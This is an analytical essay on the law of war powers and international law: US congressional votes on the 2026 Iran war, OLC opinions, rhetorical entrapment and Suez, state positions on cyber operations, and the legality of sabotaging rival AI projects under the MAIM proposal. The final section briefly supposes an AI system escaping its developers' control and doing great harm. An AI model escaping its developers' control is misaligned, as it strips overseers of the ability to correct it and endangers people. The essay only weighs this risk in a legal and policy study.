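In 2019 and 2020 Trump vetoed joint resolutions to end American involvement in the war in Yemen and to bar hostilities against Iran. On 23 June 2026 Congress passed a concurrent resolution, which he could not veto, directing him to end the war with Iran. The Senate vote was 50 to 48, and the House had already approved it. The White House said the resolution had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). Most lawyers agree that, since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, such a resolution cannot bind the president.

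Peace talks then broke down, and Trump told Congress that he had restarted the war. If the earlier hostilities had ended in April, as he claimed, the new fighting began a new sixty-day period. On 23 July the House voted 214 to 208 for another resolution to end the war, but the Senate blocked a similar one 49 to 47 (CNBC, *Congress splits on war powers resolutions*, 2026). Another attempt failed in the Senate on 24 September by 49 to 50, with four Republicans voting to end the war (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*, 2026). Vice President Vance had earlier cast the deciding vote against a resolution on Venezuela.

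By December 2026 Congress had not passed a binding law to end the war, but could still refuse to fund it. A bill providing extra money for the war would need sixty votes in the Senate, so opponents could block it with far fewer votes than they would need to override a veto.

### Is the law irrelevant?

Jack Goldsmith, an American law professor who headed OLC in 2003 and 2004 (not the Lord Goldsmith who advised Tony Blair), thinks that only politics restrains a president's use of force. In Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, he writes that he knows of no case in which OLC used its "nature, scope, and duration" condition to tell a president he could not use force. Even if that condition were an obstacle, OLC could cite its Bush administration opinion on Iraq, which is still in effect. In that opinion, OLC concluded that the president could attack Iraq to destroy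 its weapons or change its government if he judged that American interests required it.

The war on Iran supports him. It had killed 13 American service members by early May 2026, and Just Security calls it the most significant American military action without approval from Congress since the Korean War. If OLC's condition rules out anything, it should have ruled out this war. But the condition concerns the war a president expects to fight, so an optimistic forecast can satisfy it. The 38 senators asked Trump to publish any OLC opinion on Iran, which might show what forecast the lawyers received.

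Goldsmith's argument has a gap, however, because an official who drops a plan after a lawyer objects has little reason to ask for the objection in writing. The published opinions would therefore look much the same even if OLC often said no. As a former head of the office, Goldsmith is better placed than most to know about private refusals, but he ran it for less than a year.

Presidents have also kept some operations within the limits that OLC described. Obama sent no ground troops to Libya and handed command to NATO within two weeks. Trump's 2018 strikes on Syria lasted one night. Lawyers may have helped keep these operations small, but presidents also avoid long wars and American casualties because voters dislike them. The published opinions do not show whether either president wanted to do more.

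Obama's decision on Syria in 2013 is better evidence of restraint. He was preparing a strike to punish the government for using chemical weapons, but on 31 August, two days after the British parliament refused to support military action, he announced that he would first ask Congress. He said he had the authority to act without it. Support in Congress was weak, neither house held a final vote, and in September Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. The United States therefore did not carry out the attack Obama had said he was ready to order.

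The law probably contributed to Obama's decision to ask Congress in 2013. He had no Security Council mandate and no plausible claim of self-defence, and approval from Congress would have partly made up for that. But the law did not require him to ask. Trump bombed Syria over chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018 without going to Congress, and OLC approved the 2018 strikes. The Constitution had not changed since 2013, so the different outcome owed more to the two presidents and their political circumstances than to any limit OLC would have imposed.

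Bob Bauer draws a similar distinction. He was Obama's White House counsel during the Libya campaign and defended the administration's narrow reading of "hostilities". In Executive Functions' *Law and Process in the Iran Attack*, he concedes that government lawyers can nearly always find an argument for force, but he still thinks the law can restrain presidents who take it seriously enough to consult Congress before they act. After the Venezuela raid, he wanted to know when the lawyers had joined the planning. The only briefing OLC mentioned in the published parts of its memo took place on 22 December, the day before it signed the memo. By then the United States had assembled its ships and aircraft in the Caribbean.

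## Do insincere legal arguments bind those who make them?

If government lawyers can nearly always find an argument for force, as Bauer concedes, leaders need not believe the argument they use. An insincere argument may still limit a government later if others can hold the government to what it said, which political scientists call rhetorical entrapment. The best-known example in a war is Suez in 1956, when Britain and France pretended to be peacemakers and the United Nations offered to keep the peace in their place.

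### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

Jon Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, an essay first published in English in 1995, asks why purely self-interested people argue from principle. His main examples are the constitutional assemblies in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789 to 1791. Speakers may want to win over members who have no stake in the question, or to avoid the disapproval that open selfishness attracts. Weak parties can also gain by seeming principled, because opponents expect principled people to accept a loss rather than compromise.

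The principle must not suit the speaker too well. If rich people propose a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else, and claim that everyone will eventually benefit, listeners will suspect their motives. A cut for some of the rich and some poorer people is easier to defend, though the rich gain less. Elster calls this the civilizing force of hypocrisy, since selfish people give up part of what they wanted to have an argument others can accept.

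Insincere legal arguments may constrain the states that make them only slightly. By analogy, Yale wanted fewer Jewish students in the 1920s but did not want to be seen setting a quota, so it adopted a policy of geographic diversity. The policy cut admissions from New York, where many Jewish applicants lived, although it could also help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee.

Speakers must also stay consistent if they want people to believe they are sincere. Elster adds that consistency matters less if they only want to persuade, because neutral listeners may accept a good argument from someone whose motives they distrust. A government seeking votes at the UN can therefore be less consistent than one asking its neighbours to trust that its aims are limited.

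Elster thinks that pretending to argue from principle works only if some people sincerely care about principles, since otherwise there would be nobody to fool or persuade. A few such people might be enough, though he admits this is speculation. He also thinks that people debating in public find it harder to voice selfish demands and to abandon positions they have taken. Behind closed doors in Philadelphia, delegates from the slave states hardly tried to defend slavery as moral and instead threatened to leave the Union. In Paris, where crowds watched, speakers tried to outdo each other and got stuck with radical positions they had taken for tactical reasons.

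### How the European Union talked itself into enlarging

In *The Community Trap*, Frank Schimmelfennig (2001) uses a similar idea to explain why the European Union agreed to admit former communist countries when most of its members had reasons not to. In the early 1990s, only three of the twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early commitment. France feared that Germany would gain influence, while Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland expected to lose subsidies. The candidates had little to bargain with. Most did between 40% and 65% of their trade with the EU, but they accounted for no more than about 5% of its members' external trade.

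After 1989, the eastern candidates and their supporters could quote the EU's own promises. Its founding treaty let any European state apply, and Western leaders had spent the Cold War regretting the division of the continent, which required nothing of them while Soviet control kept the eastern countries out. Margaret Thatcher said in 1990 that the Community could not call these countries part of Europe "in one breath" and shut them out in the next. Many observers thought she wanted a larger Community because it would be a looser one, so her argument was probably as strategic as the old promises.

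The reluctant governments stopped objecting openly, though they did not change their minds. In 1991 France was still blocking a Community-wide commitment, yet it endorsed the membership hopes of Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland in separate treaties with them. Hungary's prime minister then announced that he trusted the French president's word. Each small promise made the next one harder to refuse, and the opponents fought over trade concessions and subsidies instead. The EU began accession talks with five of the countries in 1998, and all ten candidates had joined by 2007.

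Schimmelfennig has no direct evidence that governments gave way to protect their reputations. He relies mainly on the absence of expected objections. Governments may also have kept quiet because membership was years away and easy to promise, and he accepts that this made them more willing to consent.

Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson prefer the term "rhetorical coercion". In *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007), they argue that rhetoric often works without persuading anyone. A speaker can win by leaving an opponent with no reply that the audience would accept, whatever the opponent privately thinks. This requires an audience, because in a private meeting the opponent can say no.

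A government can be trapped in this way only if it has accepted a standard clear enough for others to recognize a breach. Someone whose opinion matters to it must also be watching, and the government must stand to lose something, such as trust, votes or help, by being inconsistent. The EU met these conditions unusually well. Its members dealt with each other constantly, and none of them risked its survival by admitting Hungary. A government at war has more at stake, and the exceptions in the UN Charter leave it more room to reinterpret what it said earlier.

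### Can a humanitarian pretext slow a war?

Many lawyers oppose a right of humanitarian intervention without Security Council approval because they expect aggressors to abuse it. The British jurist Ian Brownlie called such a rule "a general license to vigilantes and opportunists". However, Ryan Goodman, the law professor who criticized Barr's opinion on the Charter, argues in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (2006) that legalizing such interventions could discourage wars fought for other motives.

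A government that claimed to be stopping atrocities would commit itself, in front of its own public, to an aim that the other side could meet without being conquered. If the target stopped the killing or admitted observers, the attacker would find it harder to explain why it still had to invade. A demand for land leaves less room for such concessions, because one state can gain the land only if the other loses it.

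As evidence, Goodman cites studies that classify military confrontations since 1816 by what a state openly demanded. One, by the political scientists John Vasquez and Marie Henehan, estimated how likely each kind of dispute was to end in war.

| States in the dispute | Over territory | Over the other state's government | Over its foreign policy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers | 42% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 24.6% |
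| A major and a minor power | 47.8% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 20.6% |
| Two minor powers | 23.5% | 13.3% (not statistically significant) | 5% | 14.7% |

Disputes over another state's government are the closest match for humanitarian interventions, and they led to war much less often than disputes over land. But Goodman calls his inferences speculative, because these studies were not designed to test pretexts. Presumably the states that demanded land wanted it, and most of the others also wanted what they asked for. The figures therefore do not show whether a state that secretly wants land becomes less likely to fight once it calls its aim humanitarian.

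The usual counterexample is Hitler, who in September 1938 said he was rescuing the German minority in Czechoslovakia from persecution. At Munich, Britain and France let him take the regions where most of them lived, so he got what he had asked for without a war. His stated aim did not bind him, and in March 1939 he occupied the rest of the Czech lands, which his argument about persecuted Germans did not cover. But the inconsistency ended Britain's willingness to believe him, and within weeks Britain had promised to defend Poland. Goodman himself asks whether a dictatorship like Hitler's fits the pattern he expects.

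In 2003, Iraq could also have met the aim of disarmament without being conquered. Pursuing that aim probably delayed the invasion, because the United States went back to the Security Council and inspectors returned to Iraq. But the United States decided for itself whether Iraq had complied, and it invaded before the inspectors had finished their work. A limited aim restrains an attacker much more if someone else decides whether it has been met.

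### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France, whose shareholders owned most of the company, wanted the canal back under international control and Nasser out of power. In October they met Israeli leaders in secret at Sèvres, near Paris. They agreed that Israel would attack Egypt, and that Britain and France would then step in as if to separate the two armies.

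Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October. The next day Britain and France told both sides to pull back ten miles from the canal and told Egypt to let them occupy key points along it. Egypt refused, as Britain and France had expected, and they began bombing its airfields on 31 October.

Keeping up the pretence slowed the operation. The main invasion fleet needed about six days to sail from Malta, and sending it openly before Israel attacked would have exposed the plan. It reached Egypt only on 6 November, so other governments had a week to respond. On 2 November the General Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5, with only Australia and New Zealand siding with the three attackers.

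Sir Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons on 1 November that the urgent task was to separate the combatants. If the UN were willing to take over keeping the peace, he said, "no one would be better pleased than we". Lester Pearson, the Canadian foreign minister, took up the idea and proposed a UN force. On 4 November the General Assembly voted 57 to none, with 19 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General to plan one. Britain and France abstained because they could hardly oppose a force that would do the work they claimed to be doing.

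The same day, Israel indicated that it would accept a ceasefire, having taken most of what it wanted in Sinai. British ministers had to discuss whether they still had grounds for landing. Britain and France then urged Israel to hold back from the ceasefire, which it did, and their paratroops landed on 5 November. By the next day Egypt and Israel had agreed to stop fighting, and Britain and France halted at midnight, with their troops about a quarter of the way down the canal.

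Britain was also running short of dollars. Its reserves fell by $279 million in November as investors sold pounds. The United States, furious at having been deceived, would not support a British loan from the International Monetary Fund or send emergency oil until Britain gave way. The Soviet Union vaguely threatened to use rockets. On the morning of 6 November, Harold Macmillan, the British finance minister, warned his colleagues that the country could not hold out financially.

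France gave the same reason as Britain for intervening, but had arranged its own credit from the Fund in October. French leaders wanted to continue, but stopped because they could not do so without Britain. This suggests that money mattered more than the pretext, although France may also have cared less than Britain about opinion at the UN.

The timing of the withdrawal supports the same conclusion. UN troops began arriving in mid-November, but Britain announced its withdrawal only on 3 December, after weeks of American pressure. A week later the IMF approved about $1.3 billion in loans and standby credit. Eden wrote in his memoirs that the justification for further intervention ended when the fighting between Egypt and Israel did. But he never publicly admitted the agreement with Israel, so he had to give that explanation whatever his real reasons were.

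American financial pressure would probably have forced Britain out even if Eden had never mentioned separating the armies. His pretext had a smaller effect. It made the UN force hard to refuse and gave Britain a way to leave, because ministers could say that they had achieved their purpose and were handing over to the UN. Elster credits the law professor Stephen Bundy with the idea that principled argument can spare a loser humiliation.

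### When words widen a war

A leader's words can also make a war harder to end. Goodman cites the political scientist Jack Snyder's account of Lord Palmerston, the nineteenth-century British prime minister. Palmerston knew that his rhetoric differed from reality, but many of his supporters did not, and he sometimes felt he had to act on that rhetoric. He kept urging Britain's peace negotiators not to make concessions and reminding them that all England was watching. Goodman expects public commitments to hold leaders to limited aims, but in this case the public wanted more than Palmerston might otherwise have demanded.

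The binding effect therefore depends on what a government has promised. A government that promises to keep two armies apart has done so once they stop fighting. If it promises to protect people from their ruler, its task may seem unfinished while he holds power, as the governments bombing Libya argued in 2011.

Other justifications come too late to influence the decision to fight. According to the diary quoted at Nuremberg, Hitler was still looking for an excuse less than a month before Germany invaded Norway. In 2026 the United States explained its war on Iran to the Security Council ten days after it began. A government that chooses its argument this late can fit it to what it has already decided, without giving up anything to make the argument acceptable. Others can still use the argument against it later. Russia's charge of genocide allowed Ukraine to take Russia to court, but the case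 has not stopped the war.

### "I don't need international law"

A government that openly rejects a legal standard is harder to hold to it. On 8 January 2026, five days after American forces seized Venezuela's president, The New York Times published an interview in which its reporters asked President Trump whether anything limited his power abroad. He named his "own morality" and said, "I don't need international law." When they pressed him, he agreed that his government had to abide by international law, but said this depended on how one defined it.

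Critics cannot easily shame a leader for betraying a principle he has disowned, and he has less reason to choose aims that he can defend by that principle. The United States made almost no argument based on the UN Charter over Venezuela, so it did not give other governments a stated aim that they could offer to meet in another way, as Eden had at Suez.

It is less clear that a legal argument would have restrained the raid on Venezuela. In December 1989 the United States invaded Panama, partly to seize its ruler, Manuel Noriega, who faced drug charges in Florida. It told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence under Article 51, and it used a far larger force than it later did in Venezuela. The General Assembly condemned the invasion on 29 December, but American forces stayed, and Noriega surrendered to them five days later. Unlike the invasion of Panama, the Venezuelan raid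 came without the courtesy of a serious explanation to other states, but there is little sign that giving one had restrained the United States in Panama.

Trump's officials did not follow his example for long. American diplomats and allied ministers still needed a legal case, even if he felt he didn't. Two months after the interview, his officials claimed self-defence over Iran, and critics responded by quoting earlier American statements about Osirak and about the end of the 2025 war.

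His attitude did not free those allies from their own legal rules either, and Spain and Britain refused or limited the use of their bases. Such rules restrain the United States only when it needs something from states that care about the law, and it needed their bases much more against Iran than against Venezuela.

Openly disregarding the law could do more damage over time. If Elster is right that principled arguments work only while some of the audience believes in principles, governments that hear powerful leaders dismiss the law may stop responding to legal arguments from anyone. Weak states would lose most, since they often have little else to bargain with, as the eastern European candidates found. One interview could hardly have had that effect by March 2026, when the Security Council, with American support, still condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours as a breach of international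 law.

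## Why do states publish legal positions on cyber operations?

Many governments publish their view of the law on cyber operations in peacetime and say nothing about the operations themselves, whereas governments at war usually explain themselves after they have decided to fight. In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, Britain's Attorney General, Wright (2018), became the first British minister to state his country's view on record. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that 37 states had published their own positions by October 2026. The European Union counts more than 100 by including states covered only by a joint regional statement.

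Wright argued that if governments stayed silent, cyberspace would remain a grey area and become more dangerous. Governments also have a more self-interested motive for publishing their positions. The law binds all states equally, so a government that wants to enter foreign networks lawfully has to accept that other states may lawfully enter its own. When it chooses a position, it has to weigh its freedom to act against its right to complain when other states do the same.

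### Five levels

The UN Charter does not mention computers, so lawyers compare the effects of a cyber operation with those of older weapons. Wright's example of an armed attack is a state interfering with a nuclear reactor and causing widespread loss of life. To judge whether an operation is a use of force, Ney (2020), the Pentagon's chief lawyer, asked in *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference* whether the damage would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it. France goes further and does not rule out that an operation without physical effects, such as breaking into military systems to weaken French defences, could be a use of force.

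A state commits a prohibited intervention when it coerces another state in matters that state may decide for itself, such as who wins its elections. Governments disagree about whether a less serious act, merely entering a foreign network without consent, breaches the other state's sovereignty. The same thresholds would apply to sabotage of an AI project.

The level determines how the victim may respond. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop wronging it. If State B's agents are crippling State A's banks, A may disable the servers they are using or suspend a trade treaty with B. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and may target only the state responsible, so A has to be confident that B did it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, also requires A to warn B first. Just Security notes that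 Wright rejected this requirement for responses to covert intrusions because a warning could expose secret capabilities.

| Level | Example | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | Causing a reactor accident that kills many people | Use force in self-defence, by computer or with conventional weapons |
| Use of force short of an armed attack | Destroying a few machines in a factory | Take countermeasures |
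| Prohibited intervention | Changing an election result | Take countermeasures |
| Breach of sovereignty (disputed) | Entering a ministry's network without damaging it | Take countermeasures, if this is a breach at all |
| No breach | Espionage, in the view of many governments | Take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats |

The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, which would merge the top two rows.

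### Room to operate

Wright called sovereignty fundamental but denied that it contains a separate rule against entering foreign networks when the operation is neither force nor a prohibited intervention. Britain was building an offensive cyber programme at the time, and Britain's reading lets it work inside other countries' networks without their consent. In exchange, Britain cannot call a similar intrusion into its own networks illegal. This concession is limited because the same reading lets Britain respond in kind without having to justify its response as a countermeasure.

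Ney reached a similar conclusion for the US Defense Department in a speech that a Harvard law journal published as *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020). Under the department's strategy of "defend forward", American forces disrupt hostile cyber activity at its source, outside American networks. Ney acknowledged that countermeasures are often unavailable because lawyers cannot establish quickly enough that a hostile act was illegal and that a particular state was responsible. Much of the strategy would therefore lack a legal basis if every unauthorized entry into a foreign network were illegal. Ney found no general ban on such entry because too few states had consistently acted as if one existed, and cited "many States' public silence" about known intrusions as evidence.

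Brazil's delegate told a UN meeting in July 2026 that a lack of formal protest "cannot be interpreted as acquiescence", according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript. That answers the view that silence has created a right to hack, but Ney claimed only that silence had not produced a ban. A stronger reply to Ney is that no new ban is needed, because the old rule against operating on another state's territory already covers computers. Israel told the same meeting that rules from the physical world should not carry over automatically. The two sides disagree about who has to prove that cyberspace is different.

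### Room to complain

France took nearly the opposite view from Britain. *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (Roguski, 2019) points out that the French defence ministry published its paper on 9 September 2019, as a UN working group on cyber security began its first substantive session. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, reprints the text in *National position of France (2019)* (2019). France holds that any state cyberattack on French systems breaches its sovereignty, as does any effect that a state produces on French territory by digital means. It can therefore call almost every hostile operation illegal and respond with countermeasures.

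France also set limits on itself. It may not take countermeasures on behalf of another state, and it rejects preventive self-defence, although it would act against a sufficiently serious attack that was imminent and certain. France's own intrusions are a harder problem, because they presumably breach other states' sovereignty if foreign intrusions breach France's. France keeps its doctrine for offensive cyber operations secret, according to War on the Rocks, a defence website.

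In January 2024, the African Union declared that any unauthorized access by a state to infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful, even if it does no harm, according to the text reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)* (2024). Germany and New Zealand find a breach only where an operation causes at least some harm, such as a loss of function. Until then, only France, Iran and Switzerland had publicly taken the stricter view, according to Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024). The African Union has 55 members, but counting them all as supporters somewhat overstates the shift, because the African Group told the UN in July 2026 that each state keeps the right to set out its own legal position.

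The African Union's reasoning was openly strategic. It warned that a rule tolerating harmless intrusions would in practice "be reserved for the most powerful States", a phrase it took from a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice. Most African governments are more likely to be harmed by foreign hackers than to benefit from hacking others. But the African Union's position also treats ordinary espionage by computer as illegal, and some members may want to carry it out. In 2014 an American citizen sued Ethiopia for allegedly infecting his computer in Maryland with spyware, and the courts dismissed the case because Ethiopia had immunity. The African Union also took no position on countermeasures, so it has given its members many grounds for complaint without saying how they may respond.

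### Resisting the details

Russia and China prefer a new treaty to detailed interpretations of existing law. Wright said that both had accepted in 2015, as members of a UN expert group, that self-defence was relevant to the gravest cyber operations. His claim went further than the wording of the group's report, which referred to an inherent right to take measures recognized in the Charter but did not use the word "self-defence". In 2017 a successor group ended without a report because its members disagreed over self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war.

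In July 2026, Cuba's delegate repeated the country's reason for objecting publicly in 2017. If states equate a cyberattack with an armed attack, the delegate said, they can invoke Article 51 and respond with force. China asked for "greater prudence" in applying the law of war to cyberspace and called a Russian draft convention a good basis for discussion. The Russian delegation also pressed for binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026).

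Without agreed thresholds, a victim of a Russian or Chinese operation has less to cite to justify responding with force. Russia and China can accuse others of militarizing cyberspace and violating sovereignty without saying exactly which of their own operations would be illegal. Leaving the thresholds unsettled also makes it harder for them to claim self-defence if someone cripples their power grids. Russia's caution about Article 51 is selective, given how broadly its ambassador read the article in the debate on Hormuz.

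### Stuxnet and the uses of silence

A government can also publish general principles while refusing to discuss a particular operation. In 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing operators normal readings, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

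The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a handbook on cyber warfare written by lawyers, classes Stuxnet as a use of force and notes that some of those lawyers thought it was an armed attack. Ney's test also suggests that it was a use of force, since a bomb that wrecked 1,000 centrifuges would plainly be one. Yet no state formally called Stuxnet a use of force. Iran's president admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in some centrifuges, but Iran did not claim a right of self-defence before the Security Council.

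Silence about the sabotage suited everyone involved. If Iran had called it an armed attack, it would have come under pressure to retaliate against much stronger states and drawn attention to a nuclear programme over which the Security Council had already imposed sanctions. The United States and Israel did not have to defend the sabotage as prevention, and other governments did not have to take sides, much as after the strike on Al-Kibar. By contrast, it was clear who bombed Natanz in June 2025, and the United States defended that attack to the Council.

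Staying silent also had disadvantages. Iran's armed forces published a broad view of sovereignty in 2020, but by then Iran had passed up its best chance to apply such a view to a real case. When the United States charged seven Iranians in 2016 with disrupting the websites of American banks, it treated the attacks as crimes. Accusing Iran of breaking international law would have invited questions about the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz.

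France observed in 2019 that no state had ever described a cyberattack on itself as an armed attack. In 2022, a cyberattack that Albania blamed on Iran disrupted Albanian government services. Albania's prime minister considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause, which covers armed attacks. He instead cut diplomatic relations with Iran, which a state may do without showing that anyone broke the law.

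### Do governments follow their own positions?

Most cyber operations are secret, so outsiders can seldom compare them with the principles states publish. An exception came twelve days before France published its paper, when French police announced that they had taken over a server in France that controlled a network of infected computers. They had used it to delete the malicious software from some 850,000 machines, most of them in Latin America. The owners benefited, and no affected government appears to have complained. But French officials had produced effects by digital means on other countries' territory, and France's paper would call this a breach of sovereignty when other states did it to France. The African position rules out such policing abroad even when it does no harm.

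France has also made little use of its broad right to complain. In April 2025 it blamed Russian military intelligence for a series of cyberattacks, including one on the television network TV5Monde in 2015. It said the attacks violated voluntary UN norms of responsible behaviour, but did not accuse Russia of breaching French sovereignty.

American accusations have matched the American position more closely. In 2020 investigators found that Russian spies had entered at least nine federal agencies through tampered software from the company SolarWinds. The United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats in April 2021, but did not claim that the intrusion itself had broken international law. If it had, Russia could have cited the same rule against American espionage.

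Britain has been less consistent. Wright gave attacks on essential medical services as an example of a prohibited intervention, or even an armed attack. In the same speech he blamed North Korean actors for WannaCry, malicious software that had hit 48 National Health Service trusts, but didn't name a rule they had broken. He may have had good reason, since WannaCry spread indiscriminately and demanded money, so it is hard to call it coercion of the British state. But five months later Britain accused Russian military intelligence of cyberattacks "in flagrant violation of international law", again without naming a rule. One was the theft of athletes' medical files from the World Anti-Doping Agency, which is hard to describe as either force or a prohibited intervention. In 2020 Britain said that Russia had tried to undermine Georgia's sovereignty by attacking its websites, which suggests a legal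 breach even though, on Britain's own view, there may not have been one.

These cases suggest that a government's published position affects what it says about other states more than what it does itself. The best evidence that positions restrain operations is Ney's statement that Pentagon lawyers must "tread carefully" if even a few states have publicly called a type of operation a prohibited intervention. If he is right, other countries' positions may restrain the United States as much as its own position does. But Ney was describing his own department's work, and he gave no example of an operation that its lawyers had stopped.

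### What the UN had produced by late 2026

Meyer's *Global Cyber Security* (2026) recounts that, after four years of negotiation, a UN working group agreed by consensus on 11 July 2025 to create a permanent body on cyber security, the Global Mechanism. The body held its first substantive session in July 2026. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), it inherited eleven voluntary norms, a directory of emergency contacts and general agreement that international law applies to cyberspace. States had not agreed on definitions of the levels. New Zealand's delegate said that states still disagreed about when an operation becomes coercive, and 33 countries led by Switzerland asked for structured discussions on sovereignty, intervention, force and self-defence.

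Many governments cannot yet take part on equal terms. Kiribati, which has 120,000 people, sent three delegates, and the official who would write its legal position also had many other duties. One of its delegates called international law "the only defenses we have". The published positions therefore come disproportionately from countries that have lawyers available to write them.

Two smaller groups within the Global Mechanism will meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping states build expertise. They can discuss how the law applies to particular cases but cannot make decisions. The Mechanism itself decides by consensus, so any member can block a text that would make its own operations illegal. This gives governments another reason to publish their own positions, which need no one else's agreement.

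## Would a legal doctrine for sabotaging AI projects deter attacks or license them?

Governments' published positions on cyber operations mostly concern what a state may do after someone has wronged it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects before anyone has attacked. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the company Scale AI when the paper was published.

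They fear that one state will reach artificial superintelligence (ASI) well ahead of the others and use it to dominate them. They think this would most likely happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and a small lead quickly grows too large for rivals to close. If the leading state kept control of its ASI, it might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If the state lost control, the ASI could endanger everyone, including its allies.

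Threatened states would respond in steps, starting with espionage and covert sabotage. They could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a warning and a chance to stop.

Threats to sabotage AI projects are supposed to keep the peace because a government that expects to lose its project has less reason to race and more reason to accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also argue that states will want to disrupt a rival's ASI project whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They think an agreed escalation ladder, verification, and talks about red lines would make a panicked first strike less likely.

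The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But under Mutual Assured Destruction a state threatens to retaliate, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, which never became a direct war because neither side could gain from a first strike. His objection also matters in law, because a state that retaliates against a nuclear attack has plainly suffered an armed attack, while a state that sabotages a rival's computers to prevent ASI has not.

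Publishing a threat to attack AI projects could itself be illegal. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as its use, and the International Court of Justice said in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that a state may not threaten force it could not lawfully use. A government that promised to bomb any data centre running an intelligence recursion would therefore need a legal basis for the bombing before making the threat.

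### The legal routes

The lower steps of the ladder are the easiest to defend, since many governments already treat espionage as lawful. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argue that some cyber sabotage of Chinese AI development would be lawful too. They find no rule against cyber sabotage as such, but say an operation that fell short of force could still be a prohibited intervention if it coerced China. They would judge coercion case by case, according to the result the saboteur intended.

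France and the African Union would probably call the same operation a breach of sovereignty. Corn and Jensen's reading also fits MAIM badly. They have in mind operations that quietly slow a competitor, but MAIM is meant to make a rival abandon a national project, which looks a lot like coercion.

A government would probably plead self-defence for attacks that amount to force. Corn and Jensen think China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack. Like Iraq's unfinished reactor at Osirak, an AI project creates a capacity that its owner may or may not use for war. The last-chance reading of imminence helps the attacker's case somewhat, but it still requires the enemy to have decided to attack, and a government may want ASI for economic growth or its own protection. The American argument over Iran, that an old armed conflict had never ended, would be far-fetched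 against China, which the United States last fought in the Korean War.

Self-defence is even harder to invoke when the fear is that developers will lose control of an AI. An AI that escaped its developers might do terrible harm, but their government would not have attacked anyone. International law has a separate plea, necessity, for dangers that nobody intends. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may break an obligation if that is its only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn its oil, and no government protested.

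Necessity cannot excuse bombing a foreign data centre, because the same articles rule out the plea for acts of aggression. A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, as a country with its own ASI project arguably would have. It must also show that the peril is more than a possibility. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube because the environmental dangers were too uncertain. Experts disagree at least as much about the dangers of ASI. At best, the plea might excuse a cyber operation that did no more than breach sovereignty.

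A state may take countermeasures only in response to a prior wrong, and no general rule of international law forbids building a powerful AI model. A state could have grounds for countermeasures if a rival had sabotaged its networks. Even then, the ban on forcible or disproportionate countermeasures would rule out crippling the rival's whole AI industry.

The Security Council could authorize force even if no armed attack has occurred, since it need only find a threat to the peace. It has acted against weapons programmes on that basis, for example by imposing sanctions on North Korea after its nuclear test in 2006. But the United States and China, which have the leading AI projects, could each veto a resolution against itself. Authorization could still work against a smaller country, but MAIM is mainly about the great powers.

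A state can also consent to foreign forces destroying something on its territory, in which case the operation does not breach the Charter. A treaty could give that consent in advance.

### Self-defence or coercion?

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the premise of most of this analysis. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that a rival threatening its project is trying to preserve a balance of power. They say others can consider a bid for dominance through ASI an act of war. They admit that few people see it that way yet, but they expect norms to follow strategy and point out that Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

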